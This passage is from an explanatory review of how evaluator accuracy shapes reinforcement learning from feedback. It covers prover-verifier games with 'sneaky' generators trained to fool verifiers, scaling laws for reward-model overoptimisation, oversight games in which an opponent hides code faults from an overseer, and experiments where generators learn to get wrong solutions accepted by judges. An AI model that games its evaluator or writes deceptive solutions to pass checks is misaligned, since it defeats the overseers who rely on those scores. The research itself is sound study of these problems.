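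A second experiment used four public reward models with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on RewardBench, a common test of accuracy. The best teacher differed between generators. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score gave rewards with the highest variance for every generator. Its rewards also rose the most during training, but true quality did not improve to match.

### What rescaling the scores changes

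Many developers now rescale scores before using them. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used relative of PPO, samples several texts for each prompt, subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, the square root of the variance. In the example, A's three scores become −1.22, 0 and +1.22, and B's become −1.41, +0.84 and +0.56. With exact scores, this rescaling removes B's advantage, because training with A now raises true quality about 25% faster from the start. Training with A also still favours the best summary in the end.

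Real scores are rarely exact. If each of a judge's scores varies by about 0.02 between readings, A will put the worst summary above the best about 24% of the time, and rescaling turns each of those errors into a full-sized reward. The same variation hardly affects B's ranking of the two summaries, because B scores them 0.7 apart. Rescaling also can't help when a judge gives every text the same whole number, since there is no difference to enlarge. Lee and colleagues' probability-weighted ratings avoid many such ties.

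There is little direct evidence on whether the slowdown persists in practice under GRPO. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary runs that multiplying all the scores by a constant did not change the results, and they warn that doing so enlarges the noise in the updates along with the useful part. GRPO performs a different operation, dividing by each group's own standard deviation. They also state that the implications of their theory hold for GRPO, but they used it only in their comparison of public reward models, which does not include the compressed copy of ArmoRM.

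Accuracy still mattered in an experiment that did rescale within groups. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small generators with GRPO on school mathematics problems. The judge was given the problem and the proposed solution but not the right answer, and the reward it gave depended on how strongly it leaned towards calling the solution correct. The table shows results for a generator with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved 33% of 200 new problems before this training. The middle column gives the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one.

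| Judge | Correct solution scored above an incorrect one | Problems the generator solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 74.0% | 9% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 75.9% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 76.2% | 11% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 82.9% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 84.2% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 84.4% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 88.5% | 33% |

The more accurate judges lowered the generator's score less, but even the best of them only left it unchanged. A generator three times as large started at 61% and ended at 43%, 59% and 61% with the three Qwen2.5 judges, from smallest to largest. The average gain did not exceed four percentage points at any stage in any of Wang's 12 combinations of judge and generator.

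The problems may have been too hard for the smaller generator to learn from in such a short training run. When Wang rewarded it for answers that were actually correct, it gained 2.2 points, which could be due to chance. The larger generator gained 5.4 points from the same reward, so the judges' errors limited its improvement. Judging nearly nine pairs in ten correctly was enough to prevent a decline but not to produce that gain.

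### Evaluators weaker than the generator

An evaluator can be less skilled than the generator and still improve it. In the story-writing table, the highest rating went to an 8-billion-parameter generator trained with an evaluator half its size. The outcome depends on whether the evaluator's mistakes are random or systematic.

Suppose an evaluator chooses the better of two summaries 70% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to what the summaries contain. The majority of 25 independent verdicts is then right about 98% of the time. Training a reward model on many such verdicts averages out the mistakes in a similar way, so the model will score the better kind of summary higher every time, even though 30% of the verdicts were wrong. A generator trained on those scores can then learn to write the better kind consistently.

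Finding out which kind is better, with the same confidence, takes about nine times as many verdicts from this evaluator as from one that errs at random 10% of the time. Extra accuracy of this sort saves money on labels but doesn't change what the generator finally learns.

Suppose another evaluator is right 90% of the time, but always prefers a summary that invents a plausible detail, such as the man's home town, to one that does not. If it makes no other mistakes, 10% of random pairs must contain exactly one summary with an invention, which happens when about one summary in 19 has one. More labels only reinforce this error in the reward model, and the generator learns to add inventions. Once half of the generator's summaries contain an invention, half of all pairs will contain exactly one such summary, and the evaluator's accuracy will have fallen from 90% to 50%. The first evaluator would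 still be right 70% of the time, so it is the better teacher even though it scored lower on the original summaries.

A student model learns mistakes in its training labels when it can predict them from the text. OpenAI's 2020 reward model, for example, learned its labellers' preference for longer summaries. A fixed evaluator's mistakes are never fully random, because it usually repeats the same mistake on the same text. A generator that samples enough texts may find the pattern behind these mistakes, and a stronger generator may find patterns that a weaker one would miss.

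In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI coined the term "weak-to-strong generalisation" for cases where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. Their strong models usually outperformed their teachers, but they improved little on them when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the task a reward model performs. The result is some years old. The models were also learning to judge answers, so it does not show how well a strong generator would write after training on a weak judge's rewards. The conclusions on that question in the 2024 paper on weak models as teachers were more optimistic.

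Wang tried one judge smaller than its generator, with 0.6 billion parameters to the generator's 1.5 billion. The share of problems the generator solved fell from 61% to about 47%, a slightly smaller drop than with a judge of its own size. The smaller judge came from a newer model family and could solve nearly as many of the problems as the generator, so it was not a much weaker model despite its size.

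### When extra accuracy is worth paying for

Extra accuracy helps most when it applies to the text the generator writes. Razin and colleagues trained one of their reward models only on existing comparisons of other models' answers, and another only on comparisons of the generator's own answers. The first ranked 76% of pairs correctly on the standard test but only 59% on the generator's answers. The second ranked 63% correctly on the standard test and 66% on the generator's answers. A developer choosing by the standard test would pick the first, but reward models of that kind worked poorly for training and tended to cause reward hacking. Meta's *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model* also reports better results when the evaluator is trained on responses sampled from the generator it will score.

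The value of accuracy also depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate evaluator is always the best choice, even if its scores differ by only a thousandth. Short runs of reinforcement learning can gain more from widely spread scores. The evaluator's systematic mistakes matter more in longer runs, because the generator has more time to shift towards texts that the evaluator overrates. The generator also has to write better texts at least occasionally to improve at all, as Sharma and colleagues argued about feedback from stronger models.

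A developer with a limited budget may have to choose between a better judge and a bigger generator. In the story-writing experiment with verdict-only judges, an 8-billion-parameter generator trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge was rated 132 points above a 4-billion-parameter generator trained with an 8-billion-parameter judge. With reasoning judges, the smaller generator with the larger judge was 86 points ahead. A larger judge costs extra only during training, while a larger generator costs extra every time it is used, so the larger judge can be cheaper overall even where it adds fewer points.

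## Writing for a weaker checker

A developer might choose a weak evaluator even when a stronger one is affordable. People who use a generator's text often have little time and may know less about the subject than the generator. A small model can stand in for these readers during training. If the generator must write so that a small model can tell whether its text is correct, people may find the text easier to check too.

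Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this idea on grade-school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors. Their evaluator was a verifier, a model trained to predict whether a solution is correct.

### What training for correctness does to the writing

The team first trained a generator without any verifier. The reward depended only on whether a program found that the final answer matched the known one. The generator became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it began solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, the text was largely unintelligible, although it still ended in the right answer.

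Contractors then judged whether whole solutions from different stages of training were valid, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The main study had 75 contractors and almost 16,000 judgements, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. The contractors' accuracy and speed both fell as training went on. According to OpenAI's post about the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained generator's solutions as on less optimised ones. The decline was steepest on problems that the generator could not reliably solve, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes.

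Length may explain part of the decline. Contractors were told to guess from what they had read if time ran out, so a long solution would be hard to judge even if every step were clear.

A reward for the final answer gives the generator no incentive to write clearly. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that when models reason before answering, such rewards alone don't ensure that others can verify the reasoning, or even that the answer depends on it.

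### Completeness and soundness

The remedy Kirchner and colleagues tried comes from *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which adapted it from the theory of mathematical proof. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier. In one task, the verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign. The prover sends the coordinates of a spot in the image and gets more reward when the verifier answers "yes", whether or not there is a plus. If there is one, the prover's best move is to point to it. If there isn't, the prover points to the most plus-like patch it can find, and a verifier that has learned to check that patch answers "no".

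For written solutions, Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two properties:

- Completeness: the generator, when it is trying to help, writes a correct solution to every problem, and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any generator of the same kind could write.

A verifier must also accept correct solutions, since one that rejected everything would be sound but useless. Soundness is much harder to achieve than accuracy on ordinary mistakes. Suppose half of all solutions are wrong, and a verifier accepts 95% of the correct ones and 3% of the wrong ones. Then 97% of accepted solutions are right. If a generator finds a style of writing that gets 80% of its wrong solutions accepted, only 54% of accepted solutions are right. Neural networks never meet either standard exactly, so the researchers looked for a high rate of solutions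 that were both correct and accepted, and few false acceptances under a limited set of attacks.

The order in which the prover and verifier choose their strategies also matters. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier commits to a rule before the prover does, and before seeing the problem, the game's only equilibria are those where the verifier is complete and sound. If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to what the messages reveal, so the prover does best by revealing nothing. If both choose at once, the game can also reach an equilibrium where the verifier ignores the prover. Kirchner and colleagues proved a similar result for their own game. That result assumes the generators can produce any solution, and it does not guarantee that training will reach the desired equilibrium.

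### Two roles for one generator

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 machine-written problems to an existing set, then trained the verifier on half the problems and the generator on the other half. They trained the two models in alternating rounds.

Each round starts by training the verifier to score correct solutions higher than incorrect solutions to the same problem. This uses the same kind of loss as a reward model trained on human comparisons, but the labels come from the known answers instead of from people.

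The generator then trains against the finished verifier. An instruction randomly assigns it a helpful or a "sneaky" role. In both roles, training rewards solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one.

The next round starts both models from their original parameters. The verifier now also trains on solutions from the earlier generators, so it learns to reject the errors that the previous verifier accepted.

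The reward starts from each solution's verifier score minus the average for a group of solutions to the same problem. Suppose the generator writes four solutions:

| Solution | Verifier's score | Score minus average | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | +1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Incorrect | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Correct | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
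| Incorrect | −1 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |

The third solution is correct, but in the helpful role it gets a lower reward than the second solution, which is incorrect. This gives the generator a strong incentive to write solutions that the verifier can recognise as correct.

The sneaky role gives the verifier hard examples. A verifier that has seen only natural mistakes may learn to recognise sloppy writing and so accept fluent wrong solutions. The helpful generator could also raise its score by exploiting the verifier's weaknesses, as generators do with reward models. Deliberately searching for those weaknesses and training the verifier on the examples found should fix many of them before they distort the helpful generator's writing.

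This works only if the two roles produce similar-looking text. The researchers tried another reward that always ranked role-appropriate solutions above the rest, as their theory requires, but training went worse. The two roles developed styles so distinct that a very small model could tell them apart throughout training, so a verifier could do well by recognising the style without checking the mathematics. With the reward in the table, the small model could also tell the roles apart in the first round, but by the last round it did little better than guessing.

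### Results with the verifier and with people

The verifier became harder to fool. The team trained fresh sneaky generators against verifiers from successive rounds, using three different rewards, and counted how many training steps each took to find wrong solutions that scored well. The number generally rose from round to round. Larger verifiers also held out better. When the verifier had a hundredth of the generator's computing power, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps after the initial round. A verifier with a thousandth remained exploitable by two of the three attacks until the fourth round after that. (Computing power here means the computation used in pretraining.)

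The wrong solutions that fooled the verifier became more subtle. An early one about a lemonade sale discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. A later one about painting an apartment adds up the areas correctly but divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The result is four gallons of paint instead of three, and the later steps follow logically from that error. The trend was uneven, since another late solution treats November as having 11 days.

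In the helpful role, the generator grew more accurate over the rounds while its writing stayed coherent. Contractors in the main study judged its solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds, and by the end they did as well as they had on solutions from the starting generator. Checkability training therefore kept the text about as legible as it had been at the start, when the generator had recently learned from human-written mathematics, but made it no clearer. According to OpenAI, the generator's accuracy improved half as much as that of a version trained only for correctness.

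The study left out problems on which a generator's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round. It therefore shows little about the easiest and hardest problems.

The researchers also claim that people found the sneaky solutions harder to judge as training progressed. That result comes from an earlier pilot study, which they admit was poorly designed. Ten contractors had a minute to judge each solution and saw the training rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgements. Fatigue could explain why they did worse, but practice couldn't, because it should have made them better. The same pilot tested a version of training without roles, in which the generator maximised the verifier's score. The verifier became more robust, but contractors judged the solutions no more accurately in later rounds.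 This may mean that the roles are necessary for human legibility, but fatigue could also have hidden an improvement.

### How weak the verifier should be

The capability gap here is a difference in pretraining computation, and the method failed at both extremes the researchers tried.

| Verifier's computation relative to the generator's | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training was unstable and produced weak generators that wrote poorly |
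| 1/1,000 to about 1/60 | The generator improved at mathematics, and sneaky solutions became harder to find |
| Equal | The generator was accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust |

In one solution to a problem about a family's ages, the generator trained with the smallest verifier repeatedly wrote that it would define "useful concepts" and concluded that somebody had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check the mathematics at all, in which case the generator can learn only to produce whatever the verifier happens to score highly.

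When the verifier is the same size as the generator, Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky generator can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes because the two models are so similar. Another possible explanation is that a strong verifier can follow a solution with missing steps, so the generator has less need to write them out. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

The failures may also have come from the training settings. The researchers chose the mix of old and new solutions in the verifier's training data using a verifier with a thousandth of the generator's computation, then kept that mix for every other size. They acknowledge that training might have worked with the very small and very large verifiers under better settings. The main human study also used only solutions from training with the 1/1,000 verifier. People did not check whether solutions were equally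 legible across the rest of the useful range, where the evidence covers only how training behaved.

### The legibility tax

Checkability training made the generator much less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives its final accuracy as about 60%, against 80% for the version trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. The term follows *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay by their co-author Jan Leike, which defines a performance tax as the ability a model loses through training meant to make it safer or more useful to people.

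A 20-point drop in accuracy means about 20 more wrong answers for every 100 problems, which few users would accept just to make the working easier to read. It may be worthwhile when a mistake would have serious consequences and somebody will check each answer.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested how well two small models could use the written reasoning of 12 open models. The study cut the reasoning off at many points and had the small models finish each problem from there. Reasoning was rated more usable the more often they reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write somewhat less usable reasoning (rank correlation −0.39), but there were exceptions. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81%, and came eleventh for usability, while Kimi-K2-Thinking came first for usability and was among the four most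 accurate, at 70%. None of the models had been trained for legibility, so the comparison can't show how large the legibility tax would be if they had been.

A small model may not represent a hurried person well. In the same study, longer reasoning tended to be more usable to the small models (a correlation of 0.68), but a person with 45 seconds may not finish reading it. The researchers did not test their measure with people. They also found that ordinary reward models' scores had almost no relation to usability once they considered only problems that all 12 models had solved, so developers who want reasoning that weaker readers can use will probably have to reward usability separately.

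### Solving first and explaining afterwards

In the original game, one generator has to find the answer and explain it in the same text. Kirchner and colleagues suspected this made the legibility tax look larger than necessary, and proposed having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution. They also worried that rewarding a model's reasoning for how it looks could teach the model to hide its intentions. A separate rewriting model would leave the original reasoning unchanged.

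Kim and Lee built such a system, which they call a decoupled prover-verifier game. They first train a solver only for correctness and then keep it fixed. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer in its faithful role and argue for a wrong answer in its sneaky role. In the sneaky role, it also receives the right answer so it can avoid that answer without solving the problem.

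This change requires a new definition of completeness. The original definition requires the helpful generator always to be right, whereas Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept the solution whenever it is right. A translator can then be faithful and checkable even if the solver makes mistakes, because a sound verifier will reject the faithful translation of a wrong answer. During training, when the known answer shows that the solver is wrong, the reward discourages the faithful translator from making that solution especially convincing. Under the same kind of idealised assumptions as before, Kim and Lee proved that the stable outcomes of their game are exactly those in which the translator is faithful and checkable.

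The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, a 7-billion-parameter solver and translator, and 16,000 mathematics problems. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 new problems.

| System | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Original 7B model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by the faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

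The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. This was the easier part of the task, since the translator receives the answer and only has to repeat it. Making the solution checkable is harder, and there is little evidence that the translator achieved this. The sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. The faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not ask people to judge them.

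Their own example shows that a shorter solution is not necessarily easier to check, though one example can't show how common this is. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. Before training, the faithful translation calculated today's 126 books and added 42 to get 168. After eight rounds, it calculated the 126 and then gave the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation from the same round contained nearly the same working but gave the answer as 126. A reader has to do the missing addition to know which answer is right.

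The comparison with the ordinary game is also uncertain. Kim and Lee had to reproduce it with different models and several changes to the training, and its 35-point tax is much larger than OpenAI's. They point out that the ordinary generator had to write its proof immediately, while their translator could first read a finished solution. Letting the ordinary generator reason privately before writing might remove part of the tax without a separate translator. The gap between their verifier and generator in parameters was also much smaller than OpenAI's gap in computation. A preliminary trial with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier brought little visible improvement in legibility.

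A clear translation also may not describe how the solver found its answer. It lets a reader check whether the solution is correct, which is what Kirchner and colleagues mean by legibility.

### Known answers and summaries

The original game doesn't need people to compare solutions or judge their clarity, but it does need the right answer to every training problem. The answers are used to label the verifier's examples and to determine whether a solution fits the generator's role. These labels are imperfect because a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps still counts as correct. The decoupled game depends on known answers in the same ways.

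Few kinds of writing come with answers that a program can check. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that even a long mathematical proof lacks a readily available verifiable reward, because a program can't simply match it against a reference as it can a short answer. Summaries are even harder to check this way, because many different summaries of the beach post would be good, and none has a final line that a program could mark.

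The method might carry over most easily to a summary's factual claims. A generator in the sneaky role could write that the couple will drive to the beach, and a small verifier with access to the post could learn to catch the error. The claims would still need labels, which a developer could get by planting known errors in accurate summaries, much as OpenAI's researchers reversed people's roles in 2020 to test their reward model. But the sneaky generator is useful because it produces errors that nobody planned, and labelling those would take people or a stronger judge.

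A weak verifier would benefit from being able to look up facts. Roytburg and colleagues had small models mark solutions as right or wrong. In mathematics, the models were less likely to mark a correct solution wrong when its reasoning was more usable by the researchers' measure. For graduate-level science questions, this relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. They suggest that a small model can recheck arithmetic from the text but can't work out scientific facts it doesn't know. When checking a summary, a verifier can look up the facts in the source, but a person who reads only the summary can't.

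Completeness and soundness are much harder to define for relevance. A summary that omits that this is the man's first date may still contain no false statements. To call it incorrect, a developer would need human comparisons or a rule about what belongs in the summary. Alternatively, the developer could reuse the questions from listener rewards. The helpful generator would write summaries that lead a small reader to the right answers, and the sneaky generator would write plausible summaries that lead it to wrong ones. This would provide known answers, but only for what the questions cover.

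A verifier could also ask for evidence. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extends the game from a single message to exchanges between several provers and verifiers. When checking a summary, the verifier might ask which sentence in the post supports a claim and then read only that sentence, much as the verifier in the image task looks at only one spot.

Kirchner and colleagues hope that a generator trained to write checkable solutions in many subjects with known answers would also write solutions that are easier to check in subjects without known answers. They trained on a single set of fairly easy problems, so their experiments could not test this.

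## Reward hacking and the evaluator's skill

The sneaky generators in prover-verifier games learn to fool the verifier because training rewards them for it. An ordinary generator can also learn to fool its evaluator, without anyone intending it. Training favours high-scoring texts, and a text can score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrates it.

### Why selecting for score also selects for error

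Suppose an evaluator's score for a summary is the summary's true quality plus a random error, each with a standard deviation of 1. A program draws 16 summaries and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, that summary's score is 2.5 points above the mean, of which 1.25 points are true quality and 1.25 are error. An evaluator that made no errors would choose a summary whose true quality is, on average, 1.77 points above the mean.

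*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule for independent, normally distributed errors. The share of a high score that reflects real quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. Here that is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or one half. If the errors had a standard deviation of 0.5, the share would be 1 ÷ 1.25, or 80%, and the winner's true quality would be 1.58 above the mean.

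Under this rule, stronger selection always improves quality, though by less than the scores suggest. Quality can fall only if the evaluator makes its worst mistakes among the texts it scores highest. Suppose a generator writes three kinds of summary:

- 90% are ordinary, with a quality of 0 and a score of 0.
- 9.9% are good, with a quality of 1 and a score of 1.
- 0.1% contain an appealing invention, with a quality of −1 and a score of 2.

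The evaluator misjudges only pairs that contain exactly one of the inventions, which make up about one in 500 random pairs. The table shows how these errors affect best-of-n selection.

| Summaries drawn | Chance that an invention wins | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 5% | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.10 | 0.81 |
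| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | −0.26 |

The score keeps rising down the table, while quality peaks and then falls below its starting value. Reinforcement learning has the same effect when the KL penalty is weak. The optimal generator would write inventions 3% of the time with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.5, and 59% of the time with β at 0.2.

### The summarisation test of 2020

Stiennon and colleagues observed this rise and fall in human labellers' preferences. They trained several summarisers against an earlier version of their reward model, using different KL penalties so that some moved much further from the starting generator than others. Labellers then compared each summariser's output with human-written reference summaries.

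Light optimisation against the reward model made labellers like the summaries more. With further optimisation, their preference fell well below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, people were less likely to prefer summaries that the reward model scored higher.

One of these generators reached a KL of 250. The summaries were limited to 48 tokens, so training had made each token at least 180 times as probable, on average, as it was under the starting generator. A reward model's training data, if it consists of comparisons of ordinary summaries, provides no evidence about such text.

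The final reward models still worked reasonably well on text from less heavily optimised generators. They agreed with labellers on 62% of pairs written by feedback-trained models, slightly less than the rate of about 65% at which the researchers agreed with one another on such pairs.

The team also used best-of-n selection to compare its reward models with ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Labellers' preference for the selected summaries peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. This is consistent with the idea that quality starts to fall after less optimisation when the evaluator is less accurate, although ROUGE differs from a reward model in more than accuracy.

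### A formula for the rise and fall

Measuring such curves with people is expensive because each point takes many comparisons. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses to general instructions and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and recorded how the large model's scores changed.

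They measured how far optimisation had gone by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator. Two formulas fitted the results:

- Best-of-n: true quality = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: true quality = d(α − β ln d)

True quality is measured relative to the starting generator, whose average is zero. The constant α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly further optimisation erodes them. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.)

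If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives 0.8 at d = 1, peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, and returns to zero at d = 5. The KL for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so these values of d correspond to about 6 drafts, 1,400 drafts and 200 billion drafts. In this example, a developer who only selects among drafts could generate enough of them to pass the peak, but never enough to return to zero.

Reinforcement learning can move the generator much further from its starting point, because each update starts from the generator that the previous one produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the second formula peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.72 and returns to zero when d is 7.39.

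The two methods can't be compared by d, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same change in quality. When the researchers compared the methods by their scores on the smaller reward model, the results were much more similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The team chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

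Gao and colleagues connect α with random errors, which make real gains smaller than the measured gains. They think β mostly reflects the reward model's mistakes on texts unlike its training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

### What changed the curve

Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. The researchers tested models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the constants changed smoothly with size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, while β fell as the reward model grew. In the example above, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 would raise the peak from 1.36 to 1.79 and move it from d = 2.72 to d = 4.48.

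Training reward models on more comparisons also raised true quality and reduced over-optimisation. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped, but training on the same ones four times did not. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on new comparisons were equally robust, regardless of their size or amount of training data.

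Gao and colleagues optimised generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model and found that generator size mattered less than they expected. The larger generator started out better and improved less, but both reached their best quality at nearly the same KL divergence. The gap between predicted score and true quality was also nearly the same, so the larger generator did not exploit the reward model more. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

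These experiments used GPT-3 models from 2022, and their constants can't be applied to current systems. They also defined the large reward model as correct, so their curves leave out cases where human labellers prefer the wrong text. Gao and colleagues add that their models were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately, and that the formulas might fail for models that could.

The reinforcement learning formula has also fitted results from methods such as direct preference optimisation, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested these methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but about the same as that of a quadratic curve in d.

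Gao and colleagues had found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their mathematical model, the largest achievable gain grows with the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the KL and the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. The KL limits how far a generator can move towards better texts, and the number of comparisons limits how well anyone can identify those texts.

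The experiments on the number of comparisons, M, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true quality and smaller reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak in true quality followed √(ln M) closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. A curve based on ln M fit nearly as well in many of the tests, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact √(ln M) formula.

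The result from Aouad and colleagues suggests letting the KL grow with ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more units of KL. However, they only selected or reweighted texts from a fixed generator, and did not test whether the same rule holds when the generator itself is trained.

### Capability gap or judge accuracy

Developers keep improving their generators, so they need to know whether a judge that was good enough for the last one will be good enough for the next. On one account, how quickly and how deeply a generator exploits its judge depends on the capability gap between them, so a better judge may only make up for a better generator. On the other, it depends on the judge's own accuracy, so improving the judge helps regardless of how the generator changes.

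Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give a mathematical version of the gap account. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to detect or contain an opponent, and gave each model an Elo rating for each role. The overseer's chance of winning is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

An overseer rated the same as its opponent wins half the time. One rated 200 points lower wins 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins 9%.

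These ratings apply to a particular game, however, and general ability improved some more than others. In one game, two models argued for opposite answers to a question and a third judged the debate. Generally more capable models were better judges on most of the question sets but hardly any better at winning debates. The outcome of such a game depends almost entirely on the judge, as expected under the accuracy account.

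In another game, the opponent hid a fault in a computer program and the overseer tried to detect it. General ability helped the opponent more than the overseer. More able opponents succeeded more often only because more of their faults worked as intended, and their working faults were no harder to detect. The models in all of these games followed prompts and were not trained against an overseer, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

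In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write that hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", and they found that a generator hacked a weaker judge faster during training. But using a weaker judge both lowers the judge's accuracy and widens the gap between judge and generator, so either could explain the result.

### Crossing generators with judges

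In October 2026, Wang tried to separate the two accounts by training generators of different sizes with several of the same judges, so some pairings had similar gaps but different judges. These were the runs on grade-school mathematics in which more accurate judges did less damage to the generators' accuracy. The generators had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had 0.6 to 8 billion. Wang trained 12 pairings without a KL penalty, with two to four runs of each.

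To measure hacking, Wang set a threshold for each pairing before training, at the score where the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that score above this threshold. The fooled fraction measures how much of the possible increase in false acceptance has taken place:

fooled fraction = (false acceptance now − false acceptance at the start) ÷ (1 − false acceptance at the start)

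While the 0.5-billion-parameter generator trained with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, the judge's false acceptance rate rose from 0.265 to 0.86. The fooled fraction is the increase in this rate divided by the largest increase possible. It is 0 if the judge accepts wrong solutions no more often than before training, and 1 if it accepts all of them. Here it was 0.595/0.735, or 0.81 (0.82 from Wang's unrounded data).

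The fooled fraction adjusts for judges that were lenient to begin with. For the same generator, the Llama 3.2 judge's false acceptance rate rose from 0.45 to 0.91. This increase was smaller, but the fooled fraction was 0.83 because the false acceptance rate had less room to rise.

### More approval without more right answers

In 11 of the 12 pairings, Wang logged how often the judge accepted solutions to new problems, and acceptance rose in all 11. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge, acceptance of the smaller generator's solutions rose from 57% to 91%, even though that generator ended up solving fewer problems than before.

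These runs don't show the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described. Average accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four percentage points in any pairing, so further training had no clear improvement to undo. The generators moved towards errors that the judges had been prone to from the start.

The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were mostly fluent and confident. In one, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The generator worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the most accurate judge accepted it. In a sample of 220 accepted wrong solutions, the most common first error was a wrong plan (127 cases), followed by an arithmetic slip (54). Accepted wrong solutions were shorter than rejected ones in nearly every pairing, so length did not explain why judges accepted them.

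Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, but the generators had mostly become more consistent rather than better at mathematics. They sampled tokens at random during training, whereas in Wang's main test they always took the most probable token. Suppose a generator's most probable solution to a problem is right, but random sampling produces it only 40% of the time. If training raises this to 80%, accuracy on the sampled solutions doubles, although the most probable solution hasn't changed.

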